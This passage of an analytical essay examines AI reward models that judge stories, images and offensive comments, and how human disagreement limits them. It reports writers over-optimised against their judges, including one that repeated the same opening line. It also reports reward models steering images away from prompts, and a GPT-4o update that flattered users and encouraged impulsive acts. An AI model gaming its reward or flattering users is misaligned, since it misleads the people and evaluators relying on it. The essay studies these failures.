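Ying and colleagues also worry that accuracy varies widely between genres. The mathematics model got 61.5% on Chinese role-playing and 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so there were apparently only eleven pairs, and 18.2% means two right answers. Random guessing would do that badly about once in thirty tries, and the benchmark reports hundreds of scores. The results for English scripts are harder to explain by chance, though there seem to have been only 23 pairs. Thirteen of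 the fourteen prompted judges picked the wrong script more than half the time, which suggests a shared preference that the annotators didn't have, rather than guessing. AI judges may share other preferences. *StoryAlign* (2026) finds that reward models often favour stories by language models over stories by people.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, made a fairer comparison by building score-only and reasoning judges from the same three base models. They tested both kinds on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. The table gives the best result for each design in all three studies.

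| Judge | Reddit votes | Trained annotators | Screenwriters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 78% | 63% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 74% | 82% | 68% |
| Prompted | 73% | 69% | 62% |

Much of the disagreement about reasoning may come from how developers trained the judges to reason. Fein and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only to imitate another model's explanations. Li and colleagues' judges reached between 58% and 63% accuracy with imitation, and between 64% and 68% after further training by trial and error. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried both methods on one small model. Imitation raised its accuracy from 60% to 65%, and trial and error raised it to 83%.

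Even so, no design is best at everything. *RMGAP* (2026) reports 67.7% on writing tasks for a score-only model and 62.4% for a judge that generates its verdict as text. Because training by trial and error rewards only the final choice, a judge can also learn to reach the right answer through a bad analysis. Its written reasons may be worth reading, but they don't necessarily explain why it tends to be right.

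### Does disagreement set a ceiling?

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested seven score-only models on everyday requests with no single correct answer. They judged the models against the choices of users on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and pick the one they prefer. The seven models scored between 59% and 84% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests correctness. Being much better at spotting correct answers helped surprisingly little on the subjective choices, where all seven scored between 60% and 69%.

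Jia and colleagues connect this ceiling with earlier findings that human raters agree with each other only 70–80% of the time. The idea is natural, but the two numbers measure different things. Suppose 80% of readers prefer story A to story B. A model that picks A will match a random reader 80% of the time. Two random readers will agree only if both pick A or both pick B, which happens

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

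of the time. So a model can match readers more often than they match each other.

A reward model can't always predict which of two stories a reader will prefer, because readers disagree. If everyone agreed about 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, readers would agree with each other 70% of the time, and no model could match them more often than that. In general, when readers agree 70% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 70% and about 82%. A model at 69% may therefore be close to the highest accuracy possible or more than ten points below it. Only one user judged each pair in Jia and colleagues' data, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed.

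Agreement also depends on the stories and the question. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 77–85% of their overall preferences between stories, but they were comparing a specially trained model with the ordinary version, which may have made many choices easy. Agreement is usually lower when people judge one quality at a time. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports agreement between experts of 0.27 to 0.39 on plot, pacing, character and similar qualities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), agreement among three raters was 0.23 on craft and 0.04 on originality. The ceiling on agreement about fiction probably varies with the stories and the readers.

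As with captions, the average can be fairly predictable even when individual readers disagree this much. In the same study, automatic scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.62 for craft and 0.44 for originality. This helps explain why judges do better on the Reddit pairs, where they predict a crowd's total and only when one story had a clear lead, than on LMArena's, where they predict one person's click. But an average of very few people may not mean much. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote largely reflects who happened to vote.

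An average can also be a poor guide to individual preferences. *SlopBench* (2026) describes an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who estimated a separate ranking of chatbots for each of 115 voters. The personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different method gave 0.43, so the exact figure is very uncertain, but both are well below what we would expect if the voters shared the same taste.

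One way past the ceiling is to tell the model whose taste to use. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair and write down why someone might prefer either reply. Given the reasons for one side, a small model they had trained picked that side about 97% of the time. The test was easy, because GPT-4o had written the reasons while looking at the same two replies. More interestingly, the same small model could apply opposite tastes. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 first of twelve chatbots when the criterion was detailed analysis and last when it was brevity. A relativist would expect this, and could add that some of the errors below the ceiling may be judgments that fit a different person's taste.

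### Training a writer to please the judge

Developers often want a judge to train a *writer*, a model that produces stories. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the writer produces two stories for a prompt and the judge picks one. Training then makes the writer slightly more likely to produce the chosen story and less likely to produce the other. The process repeats with the updated writer for hundreds of rounds.

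Suppose the judge slightly overrates stories that open with a storm. This lowers its accuracy on a fixed test set by a few points. But in training, the writer is rewarded for every storm, and soon most of its stories have one. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but the writer can learn to exploit a consistent error. The new stories also look less and less like the ones the judge learned from, so its accuracy on the old stories becomes a worse guide to its accuracy on the new ones. *POLARIS* (2026) describes such reward models as going stale. The general problem is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising after the thing it was supposed to measure has stopped improving.

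To detect over-optimisation, you need a second judge that the writer isn't training on. Raychev and colleagues couldn't ask people about every version of every writer, so they built a "gold" judge by training a fairly large model on 21,000 of the Reddit pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79% of another 1,000. They then froze it and used its choices to train smaller judges, which they used to train the writers. Every ten rounds, the gold judge compared the writers' latest stories.

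In one run, a small reasoning judge trained a writer of the same size. Between rounds 320 and 460, that judge's rating of the writer rose by 163 Elo points, while the gold judge's rating fell by 301. Elo differences can be converted into win rates. Given a story from the writer at each round, the judge used in training would have picked the later one about 72% of the time, and the gold judge would have picked it about 15% of the time.

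More accurate judges didn't always train better writers. Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on fixed pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave a higher rating to the writer trained with the answer-only judge. In another test, the gold judge rated a writer trained with a 79%-accurate reasoning judge above one trained with a later, 82%-accurate version of the same judge.

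These results show that a writer can get better by one judge's standard while getting worse by another's, and that you can't tell which judge to train with from accuracy on old stories. They don't show what human readers would think, because the gold judge learned from votes on human-written stories and nobody checked whether it still agreed with people about the trained writers' stories. It was also an answer-only judge from the same family of models as the small ones, so it may have favoured writers trained by judges that shared its quirks. When a different and much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it picked the answer-only side's story in 42 of them, about what chance would give.

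In one of the runs with a high gold rating, 94% of the writer's stories opened with the same line. The gold judge also missed this repetition, which readers would probably notice.

Other teams did ask people, on a smaller scale. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their score-only model to pick the best and worst of each batch. Crowd workers preferred the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored 41% of the time, which is better than chance, but not by much for the top and bottom of 64 stories. Li and colleagues trained two writing models that differed only in the judge used for training, and human readers preferred the one trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. This doesn't contradict Raychev and colleagues, because the other judge was a score-only model, not an answer-only one. But it is better evidence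 about readers because it comes from their own choices.

### Why approval rewarded flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the new reward.

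In a trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

If human responses set the standard, it isn't obvious what the mistake was. The approval was presumably sincere, and there was plenty of it.

Human responses don't set the standard for much of what people ask a chatbot. If someone asks whether their savings will last until they retire, a reassuring reply is wrong if the money will run out, however many people like it. The puzzle about an evaluator's authority is limited to questions that do depend on human responses, such as whether a poem is moving or whether a reply is good company.

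For those questions, a response-dependent standard specifies the conditions under which a response counts. A user who presses thumbs-up has just read a single reply, hasn't acted on it yet, and doesn't know what the model tells other people. Suppose Nadia shows the chatbot a weak short story, and it calls the story brilliant. She is delighted and presses thumbs-up, but then finds out that it calls nearly every story brilliant. She would probably want to take her approval back, because she was pleased to hear that *her* story was good, and the praise carried no information about it. Her delight was real, but that doesn't make it count in the story's favour, just as real laughter doesn't count in a joke's favour when the listener has breathed nitrous oxide.

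This repair still lets human responses set the standard. It adds only the condition that the user knows how the model responds to much worse stories, which you can check without first deciding which replies are good. You could show people the chatbot's reactions to five other stories and then ask them to rate its reaction to their own.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement about the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That changes the conditions too, and it should help when bad advice has consequences that people notice. It may not help Nadia, because waiting improves her response only if she learns something in the meantime. If she never shows the story to anyone else, she could stay satisfied for years.

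The expert testers had better conditions for judging than the users. They spent a lot of time with each new model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, which gave them something like the practice and comparison that Hume wanted in a critic. But they hadn't explicitly reported flattery as a problem, and one good hunch doesn't show that testers should usually overrule users.

The writer that keeps using one favourite opening line raises the same question about reading conditions. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalise the repetition. A person who reads one story may like the opening, but someone who reads ten will be sick of it. If the developer is building a tool for people who read a story every night, the raters should read in batches, because their reaction to the tenth story matters most.

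Better conditions won't settle every case. Suppose Nadia knows that the chatbot praises everyone but still enjoys its praise after a bad day. On the actual-response and relativist readings, the reply may be a good source of comfort, and her thumbs-up is decent evidence that it is. On the merit reading, her story still doesn't deserve the praise. Both can be true, but using her thumbs-up to train a model to judge short stories would treat her enjoyment as evidence of the story's merit.

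## Image beauty scores and the taste they help to form

People can say how much they like a picture in a second or two, while judging a short story takes minutes. Developers have therefore collected ratings for hundreds of thousands of pictures and used them to train *aesthetic predictors*, models that predict the rating people would give a picture. Developers use these scores to help choose which pictures an image generator learns from, which affects the pictures people later see. If people come to like what they see, the scores could change the taste they are meant to predict.

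### How LAION scored two billion pictures

The best-known predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI research. In 2022 LAION had links to 2.37 billion web pictures with English captions and wanted to pick out the attractive ones. *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022), by LAION's founder Christoph Schuhmann, describes the method. People first rate how much they like pictures on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, then turns each picture into a long list of numbers. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until these sums are as close as possible to people's ratings. The predictor can then score any picture without new human ratings.

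About 1.2 billion of LAION's pictures scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and only 625,000 at least 6.5. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the first version of this popular free image generator on the pictures that scored at least 5, a cut-off that excluded about three quarters of the collection.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three sources.

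| Source | Pictures | Ratings per picture | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of an English-language photo contest site |
| SAC | 146,372 AI images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web pictures | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

SAC and LAION-Logos supplied 40% of the pictures, and most of those had a rating from only one person, so much of the "average" taste is individual taste. Members voting in the contests judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs on grim themes like fear tended to get lower marks, and a predictor without information about the theme can treat the grimness as a flaw.

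Schuhmann also made some design choices by looking at the results himself. More complex networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the simple model because he preferred its ranking of LAION's pictures. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reflects one man's taste. That seems a bit strong, since he chose between models that predicted other people's ratings about equally well.

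To find out which pictures get high scores, Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern western art. They used 6.5 as the cut-off because researchers often treat it as the mark of a high-quality picture. Only 177 of the museum's images passed, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Nothing from the African, Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman collections did. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 paintings by the cityscape painter Edouard Cortès scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. In LAION's own collection, pictures whose captions mention women passed more often than expected by chance, and pictures whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often.

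Taylor and colleagues interpret the museum results as showing a western, imperial taste. But the typical score for European sculpture and decorative arts was 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest, at 4.29. Presumably catalogue photographs of pots score low wherever the pots come from. Their other description, that the score is closer to a measure of photorealism, fits most of the results better, but it doesn't explain the high scores for Hokusai's woodblock prints.

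On the actual-response reading, the score could predict fairly well how members of a photo contest site would rate a photograph. There is much less reason to trust it to predict what anyone would think of a Picasso. The qualified-judge reading also requires that the raters were qualified to judge a Picasso, which nobody has shown.

### Scoring a picture together with its prompt

LAION had released no successor by January 2026, and researchers still use its predictor to compare image generators. But the predictor takes only the picture as input, so its score can't reflect whether the picture matches the user's prompt. To train generators, developers now commonly use reward models that score a picture together with the prompt. PickScore learned from the choices of people who typed in a prompt and chose between the resulting pictures. Others, such as ImageReward and the HPS series, learned from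 annotators who ranked several pictures for the same prompt.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a more recent design. Its developers trained a Bradley–Terry model on about 5 million votes between pictures from more than 100 generators. They then combined it with separate scores for whether a picture included what the user asked for and left out what the user didn't want, and a penalty for known ways of gaming the reward. The penalty is sensible, since a generator can easily over-optimise a score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), none of the existing reward models consistently gave lower scores to pictures with obvious structural errors.

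These models also learn habits from their raters. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all four were AI-generated, though two were real photographs. Even when asked to rank by fidelity or quality, people tended to put the real face they found more attractive above the other real face. The tendency was stronger when they were asked to rank by aesthetic preference.

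The team then used software to alter one feature of a face at a time and measured how the scores changed. Of 40 features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of five reward models, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. ImageReward was the exception, perhaps because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Editing can damage a picture, so the team also tested HPSv3 on real photographs, where the correlation was 0.35.

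Whether this is a bias depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to predict how much people like a picture, it should favour attractive faces, because people do. If it is meant to measure fidelity, the raters made a mistake, since both pictures were real photographs. If it is meant to measure how good a portrait is, the sitter's good looks seem to be the wrong sort of reason for a high score. Most of us can tell a good portrait from a portrait of a beautiful person, but a single score combines the quality of the portrait with the beauty of the sitter.

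The effect gets much larger when a developer optimises a picture for the score. An image generator starts from random noise, and a method called ReNO repeatedly adjusts that noise to raise the score. Mannering and colleagues applied it to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Before the adjustments, faces from a generator called PixArt-α matched the prompt, averaging 0.15 on a separate model's attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1, the faces averaged 0.87 and no longer matched the prompt, although their HPSv2.1 score had risen.

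Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same method with prompts that didn't mention race, such as one for a doctor at work in a hospital. They started from pictures of Black people. Software classified more than 80% of the people as White after optimisation with HPS or ImageReward. In a separate test, PickScore raised the share of sexualised or otherwise unsafe pictures by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

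*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four scorers including LAION's predictor and PickScore, reaches the more reassuring conclusion in its title. The two audits may not conflict, because a preference too small to matter when you score finished pictures can matter a lot when you adjust a picture twenty times in a row to raise its score. Either way, it would be hard to defend the changed pictures as what the raters wanted, because the raters had chosen between finished pictures and nobody had asked them whether the doctor should be White.

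### Asking for an ugly picture

People sometimes want a picture that is bleak, blurred or ugly. A satirist may want clashing colours, and an illustrator may need to show a frightened child. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether reward models favour such pictures when the caption asks for them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that annotators normally mark down, such as gloomy lighting or broken shapes. Image generators then made a picture from each version, and each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. A large language model whose judgments agreed well with people's judged which picture followed that caption better, and that picture counted as the right answer.

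HPSv3 gave the higher score to the right picture 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. HPSv2.1 was right 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. BLIP, an older model that only matches pictures with captions, got 97%, so the captions weren't too hard to understand. Guo and colleagues say that reward models do very poorly on this test, which is true of the HPS models from version 2.1 on, but PickScore did as well as GPT-5.

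HPSv3 did even worse with emotions. The team made pictures of happy people, edited them so that only the emotion changed, and supplied a caption that specified the negative emotion. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that matched the caption 44% of the time for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger.

They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and used a generator to make a clean version of each scene. Even when the caption asked for the unusual style, HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Part of that gap may come from a general advantage for polished AI images, since every comparison was between a real photograph and a generated one. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.2, while high-scoring AI images typically get between 10 and 15.

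Developers use scores from models like HPSv3 to measure how good a picture is for the person who asked for it, and prettiness is a poor measure of that when the person asked for something harsh. HPSv3's low score for *The Scream* can be defended on the grounds that the painting isn't pretty, and Guo and colleagues concede that the models do what their makers intended. But Hume's critic, who judges a work partly by whether it achieves its purpose, wouldn't mark down a frightening picture for being frightening.

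HPSv3 also filtered out much of the evidence for unusual tastes. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and training used only pairs on which the annotators agreed almost completely. This makes the labels more consistent, but the pictures people disagree about are often unconventional.

Guo and colleagues accept that a company can reasonably supply attractive pictures by default, since most users want them, but they object when the default overrides an explicit request. They point out that Google's Nano Banana generator can make both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well, so users don't have to give up one to get the other. They also worry about what they call *reversed alignment*, where a generator keeps returning prettier pictures than users asked for, and users may gradually give up and start to want the prettier ones.

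### Eight markets for the same songs

The best evidence that showing people what others like can change what they choose comes from music. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

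The eight charts did not look much alike, even though the songs and the kinds of people were the same everywhere, so downloads did not simply reveal what people liked. The gap between hits and flops was also wider in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and both effects got stronger. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere in the charts.

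In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, the researchers showed 12,207 participants a false chart that reversed the real one. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole didn't settle into the reversed order, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover from a bad start if enough people ignore the crowd and choose it, because their choices give others a reason to choose it too. So a false verdict can partly make itself true, but probably not for every song.

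The experiments measured what people downloaded, which isn't quite the same as what they liked. A high count may only have led more people to try a song. Each person could take part only once, so nobody knows whether anyone's taste had changed a month later.

The evidence that AI images change taste is thinner still. The audits of reward models measured pictures and didn't study the people who look at them. Mannering and colleagues cite earlier research linking exposure to idealised faces online with body dissatisfaction, but that research doesn't show which pictures people enjoy. Arielli, in *Made by and for humans?* (2024), suggests that AI's role in selecting and distributing images may be making taste more uniform, and mentions commentators who see the same look spreading through cafés, hotels and homes. Some of that commentary dates from 2021, before image generators became popular,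 so it bears more on social media than on AI images. Seeing polished pictures for years probably affects people's taste, but these sources don't show how large the effect is or whether it lasts.

### If taste moves, does the standard move?

Suppose that 55% of people prefer glossy pictures to grainy ones, and that a score trained on their choices fills the internet with gloss. Each year, a tenth of the people who still prefer grain get used to gloss and switch. After ten years, the share who prefer grain has fallen to

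45% × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 16%.

The verdict that glossy pictures are better now matches the taste of 84% of people, up from 55%, although the model hasn't learned anything. If the developer had accidentally reversed the score at the start and filled the internet with grainy pictures, the same process would have left 81% of people preferring grain, and that verdict would also have become true by changing people's taste.

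Whether "true" is the right word depends on whose sensibility sets the standard. We could fix the standard to people as they are now by adding "actual" to the formula, as some philosophers do for colour. On that standard, if glossy pictures are no better than grainy ones by our present taste, they won't be better in ten years either, even if people have come to prefer them. The score will have distorted people's taste, making them worse at noticing what is good.

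A standard based on human taste can only be fixed to the taste of a particular date, and it is hard to justify choosing today. People at first rejected Expressionism and abstract art, and a standard fixed then would always rate those paintings as bad. Fixed tests also become outdated. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, Yao and Qiu gave five small AI models a test with 50 pairs of abstract designs, where one design in each pair has deliberate faults. The models chose the better design 49.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for adults in 1979. Yao and Qiu doubt that the 1979 data still reflects current taste, so it is unclear how adults would do today.

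Magazines, advertising and social media have already shaped present taste. Salganik and colleagues could find out what people liked without outside influence only because nobody had heard the songs before, and no comparable group exists for pictures in general.

The other option is to let the standard follow whatever people come to like. This fits the history of art better, and it avoids telling people in the future that they are all wrong about their own pleasures. But it means that a good record is almost no evidence that the model judges beauty well. In the example, the score's accuracy rises by 29 points because people changed, not because the model got better at judging pictures. Similarly, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause a run that makes it fail, but this doesn't show that the person who started the rumour was an expert on banks. The score doesn't get constitutive authority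 this way either, because it causes the responses that make its verdict correct, but its own output isn't one of them.

If the standard changes with people's taste, it is also hard to say what would be wrong with a system that taught everyone to enjoy only pictures of sunsets. Those pictures would be excellent by the new standard. You could object that people had lost the pleasure they used to get from other pictures, and I think that is a good objection. But it concerns how much pleasure people get, so a defender of the system could answer it by showing that they now get even more from sunsets.

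Both problems mostly go away on the merit reading, because what people come to like doesn't determine what deserves to be liked. But then a high score can't become true by changing what people like, and it isn't strong evidence of merit either. A relativist can consistently say that grain is better relative to the old taste and gloss relative to the new one, but that doesn't settle which taste a developer should build for.

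### Should a machine share human taste?

Arielli doubts that there is one human taste for a machine to match. Preferences differ between people and cultures, and a person who loves ornament may later find it fussy. Most people might rate a sunset above a trash can, but a system that always follows such averages will produce what Arielli calls artificial kitsch, which is pleasant at first but soon dull. Fitting the system to each user avoids the average, but it could leave people in an "echo chamber" where they see only what they already like.

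Arielli also asks whether AI should be limited to human taste. A system could compose music as demanding as Schoenberg's, or write something like *Finnegans Wake*, for the few people who can follow it. It could even make works too complex for any human to follow, though complexity alone hardly makes music good. It would then have to simplify those works for us, the way a chess program can play below its strength.

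The more practical suggestion is that the public could learn to appreciate the new works. That would change people's taste on purpose, but it doesn't sound like a distortion. Jane does the same to Tim when she persuades him to give the jazz album another chance. So a change in taste isn't bad simply because a person or system caused it.

The difference seems to be what people know when their taste changes. Tim still has his old records and can go back to them if the album turns out to be a waste of time. The people in the example came to prefer gloss because they hardly saw anything else. This suggests a compromise in which the standard may change, but a new preference counts only if people have had a fair chance to compare it with the alternatives. This is a condition on K in the original formula, much like the requirement that Nadia know how the chatbot responds to other people's stories.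 It doesn't settle everything, since even a fair comparison depends partly on what someone grew up with.

A developer could at least check whether a score reflects users' taste or shapes it, using Salganik and colleagues' method of keeping some people out of the system's influence. The developer could show a random group of users a wide mix of pictures that the score hasn't filtered, then compare their preferences with everyone else's after a year or two. In the example, 55% of that group would still prefer gloss after ten years, while the share among everyone else would have risen to 84%. The system would have caused that 29-point difference, so the developer shouldn't count it as evidence that the score was right.

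## Rating offensive language when the raters disagree

When a model trained on other people's ratings scores grainy pictures too low, people who like grain lose some pleasure. Scores for offensive language can do more harm. A website may delete your comment because a model scored it as offensive, or leave up an insult to you because the raters whose judgments trained the model didn't mind insults like it, possibly because they weren't the targets.

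People who argue about a remark often confuse the claims that it offended someone, that it would offend most people, and that it is offensive. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

A woman on a bus takes offence when a stranger offers her his seat, because she thinks he is calling her old. The offer offended her, but it wouldn't offend most people and it isn't offensive. Now suppose most people in a small town disapprove of interracial marriage, and a mixed couple writes a wedding announcement for the local paper but never sends it. The announcement would offend most people there, but it has offended nobody and it isn't offensive. Or suppose someone posts a neo-Nazi code number under a photograph of a synagogue. The post is offensive even if few people would recognise the number and none of them see it.

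On the actual-response reading, with the majority as the reference group, the last two cases are impossible, because "offensive" just means "would offend most people". You can handle the code number by counting only the responses of people who know what it means. This doesn't help with the announcement, since the townspeople understand it. To get that case right, you have to exclude their responses as prejudiced, or appeal to a wider public and hope that it is less prejudiced.

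### How a comment gets its score

The best-known scorer of offensive language is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a comment a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The scores are based on human ratings. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* describes one collection in which 3 to 10 people usually rated each comment. If 7 out of 10 call a comment toxic, a model trained on the ratings might learn to predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 likewise means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic,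 which would make the score a predictive verdict.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and concludes that the score doesn't match the share of raters who would object. Jigsaw scaled its scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and few websites have that large a share. Suppose that in such a collection, four out of five comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic, so the odds are 4 to 1. On a website where one comment in ten is toxic, there are nine harmless comments for every toxic one. If the comments are otherwise similar, the odds at the same score fall to 4 to 9, and only 4/13 of those comments, or about 31%, are toxic.

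It is also unclear which response the score predicts. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away, but the raters' instructions let them call a comment toxic for either reason. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time there, so toxic posts apparently keep some people reading. A rater who asks whether a comment would make *others* leave is predicting other people's reactions, a kind of judgment researchers call "vicarious offense" (*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, 2025). A model trained on such judgments predicts the raters' predictions, and the people whose reactions matter may not be among the raters.

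Some early scores were defensible as ratings of rudeness but terrible as ratings of offensiveness. In 2017 MIT Technology Review reported that "Trump sucks" scored 96%, "The Holocaust never happened" 21%, and the neo-Nazi code "14/88" 5%. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* found that a harmless sentence in which the writer mentions being a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

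Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

A website can make a final decision based on even an uncertain prediction. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes a comment-section add-on that rejects any comment scoring above a threshold, 0.8 by default.

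Perspective will shut down within weeks. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. On Discourse, a forum for people who run online communities, users have discussed switching to general language models. Those models can understand context much better than Perspective, but a community owner who asks one whether a comment is offensive usually won't know whose reactions the answer reflects.

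### How pooling hides a group

Suppose a remark insults a religious minority. It offends 90% of the group's members and 10% of everyone else, and the group supplies 20% of the raters. The pooled figure is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

If you give the group and everyone else equal weight, it becomes

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

In general, if w is the group's share of the weight, the figure is 0.1 + 0.8w. For the figure to reach a threshold of 0.8, the group would need seven eighths of the weight.

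Majority voting hides the group's view even more. If you draw five raters at random from the original pool, the chance that at least three find the remark offensive is only about 11%. A dataset that keeps only the majority's answer will therefore usually record the remark as inoffensive, even though it offends nine out of ten of the people it insults.

The arithmetic is correct either way, so it can't determine which weighting is right. If the raters mirror a website's readers and you want to know how likely a random reader is to object, the answer is 26%, but if you want to know how the group takes the remark, it is 90%. The result of equal weighting depends on how you divide people up, which makes it a less fair compromise than it sounds. If you split "everyone else" into four religious groups, each with 10% offended, weighting all five groups equally gives 26% again.

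### Making disagreement the subject

Researchers long treated disagreement between raters as noise and averaged it away. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) instead asked who disagrees and why. They had 641 Americans rate 15 short posts and answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, including one whose writer claimed that disliking Black doctors was just a preference.

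The raters' beliefs mattered more than their race. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5, and white participants rated it at 3.59. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, which is strong for this kind of study. In a second study with 571 posts, more conservative raters found posts in African American English somewhat more offensive than other raters did.

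Raters with racist beliefs count as much as anyone else in the reference group on the actual-response reading, but Hume's demand for freedom from prejudice would seem to exclude them on the qualified-judge reading. The scale covers both denial that racial inequality exists, which you can check against facts, and resentment of minorities, which requires a value judgment. So even a sensible rule for excluding raters relies partly on a view about which attitudes are bad.

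Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with different people's ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people low on it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the team called this part of the study a pilot, so the result is more a reason to check a classifier for bias than proof that it is biased.

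Most datasets have too few raters per item to study disagreement closely. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. After removing 19 people whose work looked careless, they had 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. Safety covers misinformation and dangerous advice as well as offence, and it can be hard to judge. In one item from a companion set, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it. The raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason.

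Company experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. This gap might show that ordinary people miss dangers, but majority voting probably explains some of it. Only a third of all the ratings were "unsafe", and a conversation that 40 of the 104 raters called unsafe would still count as safe.

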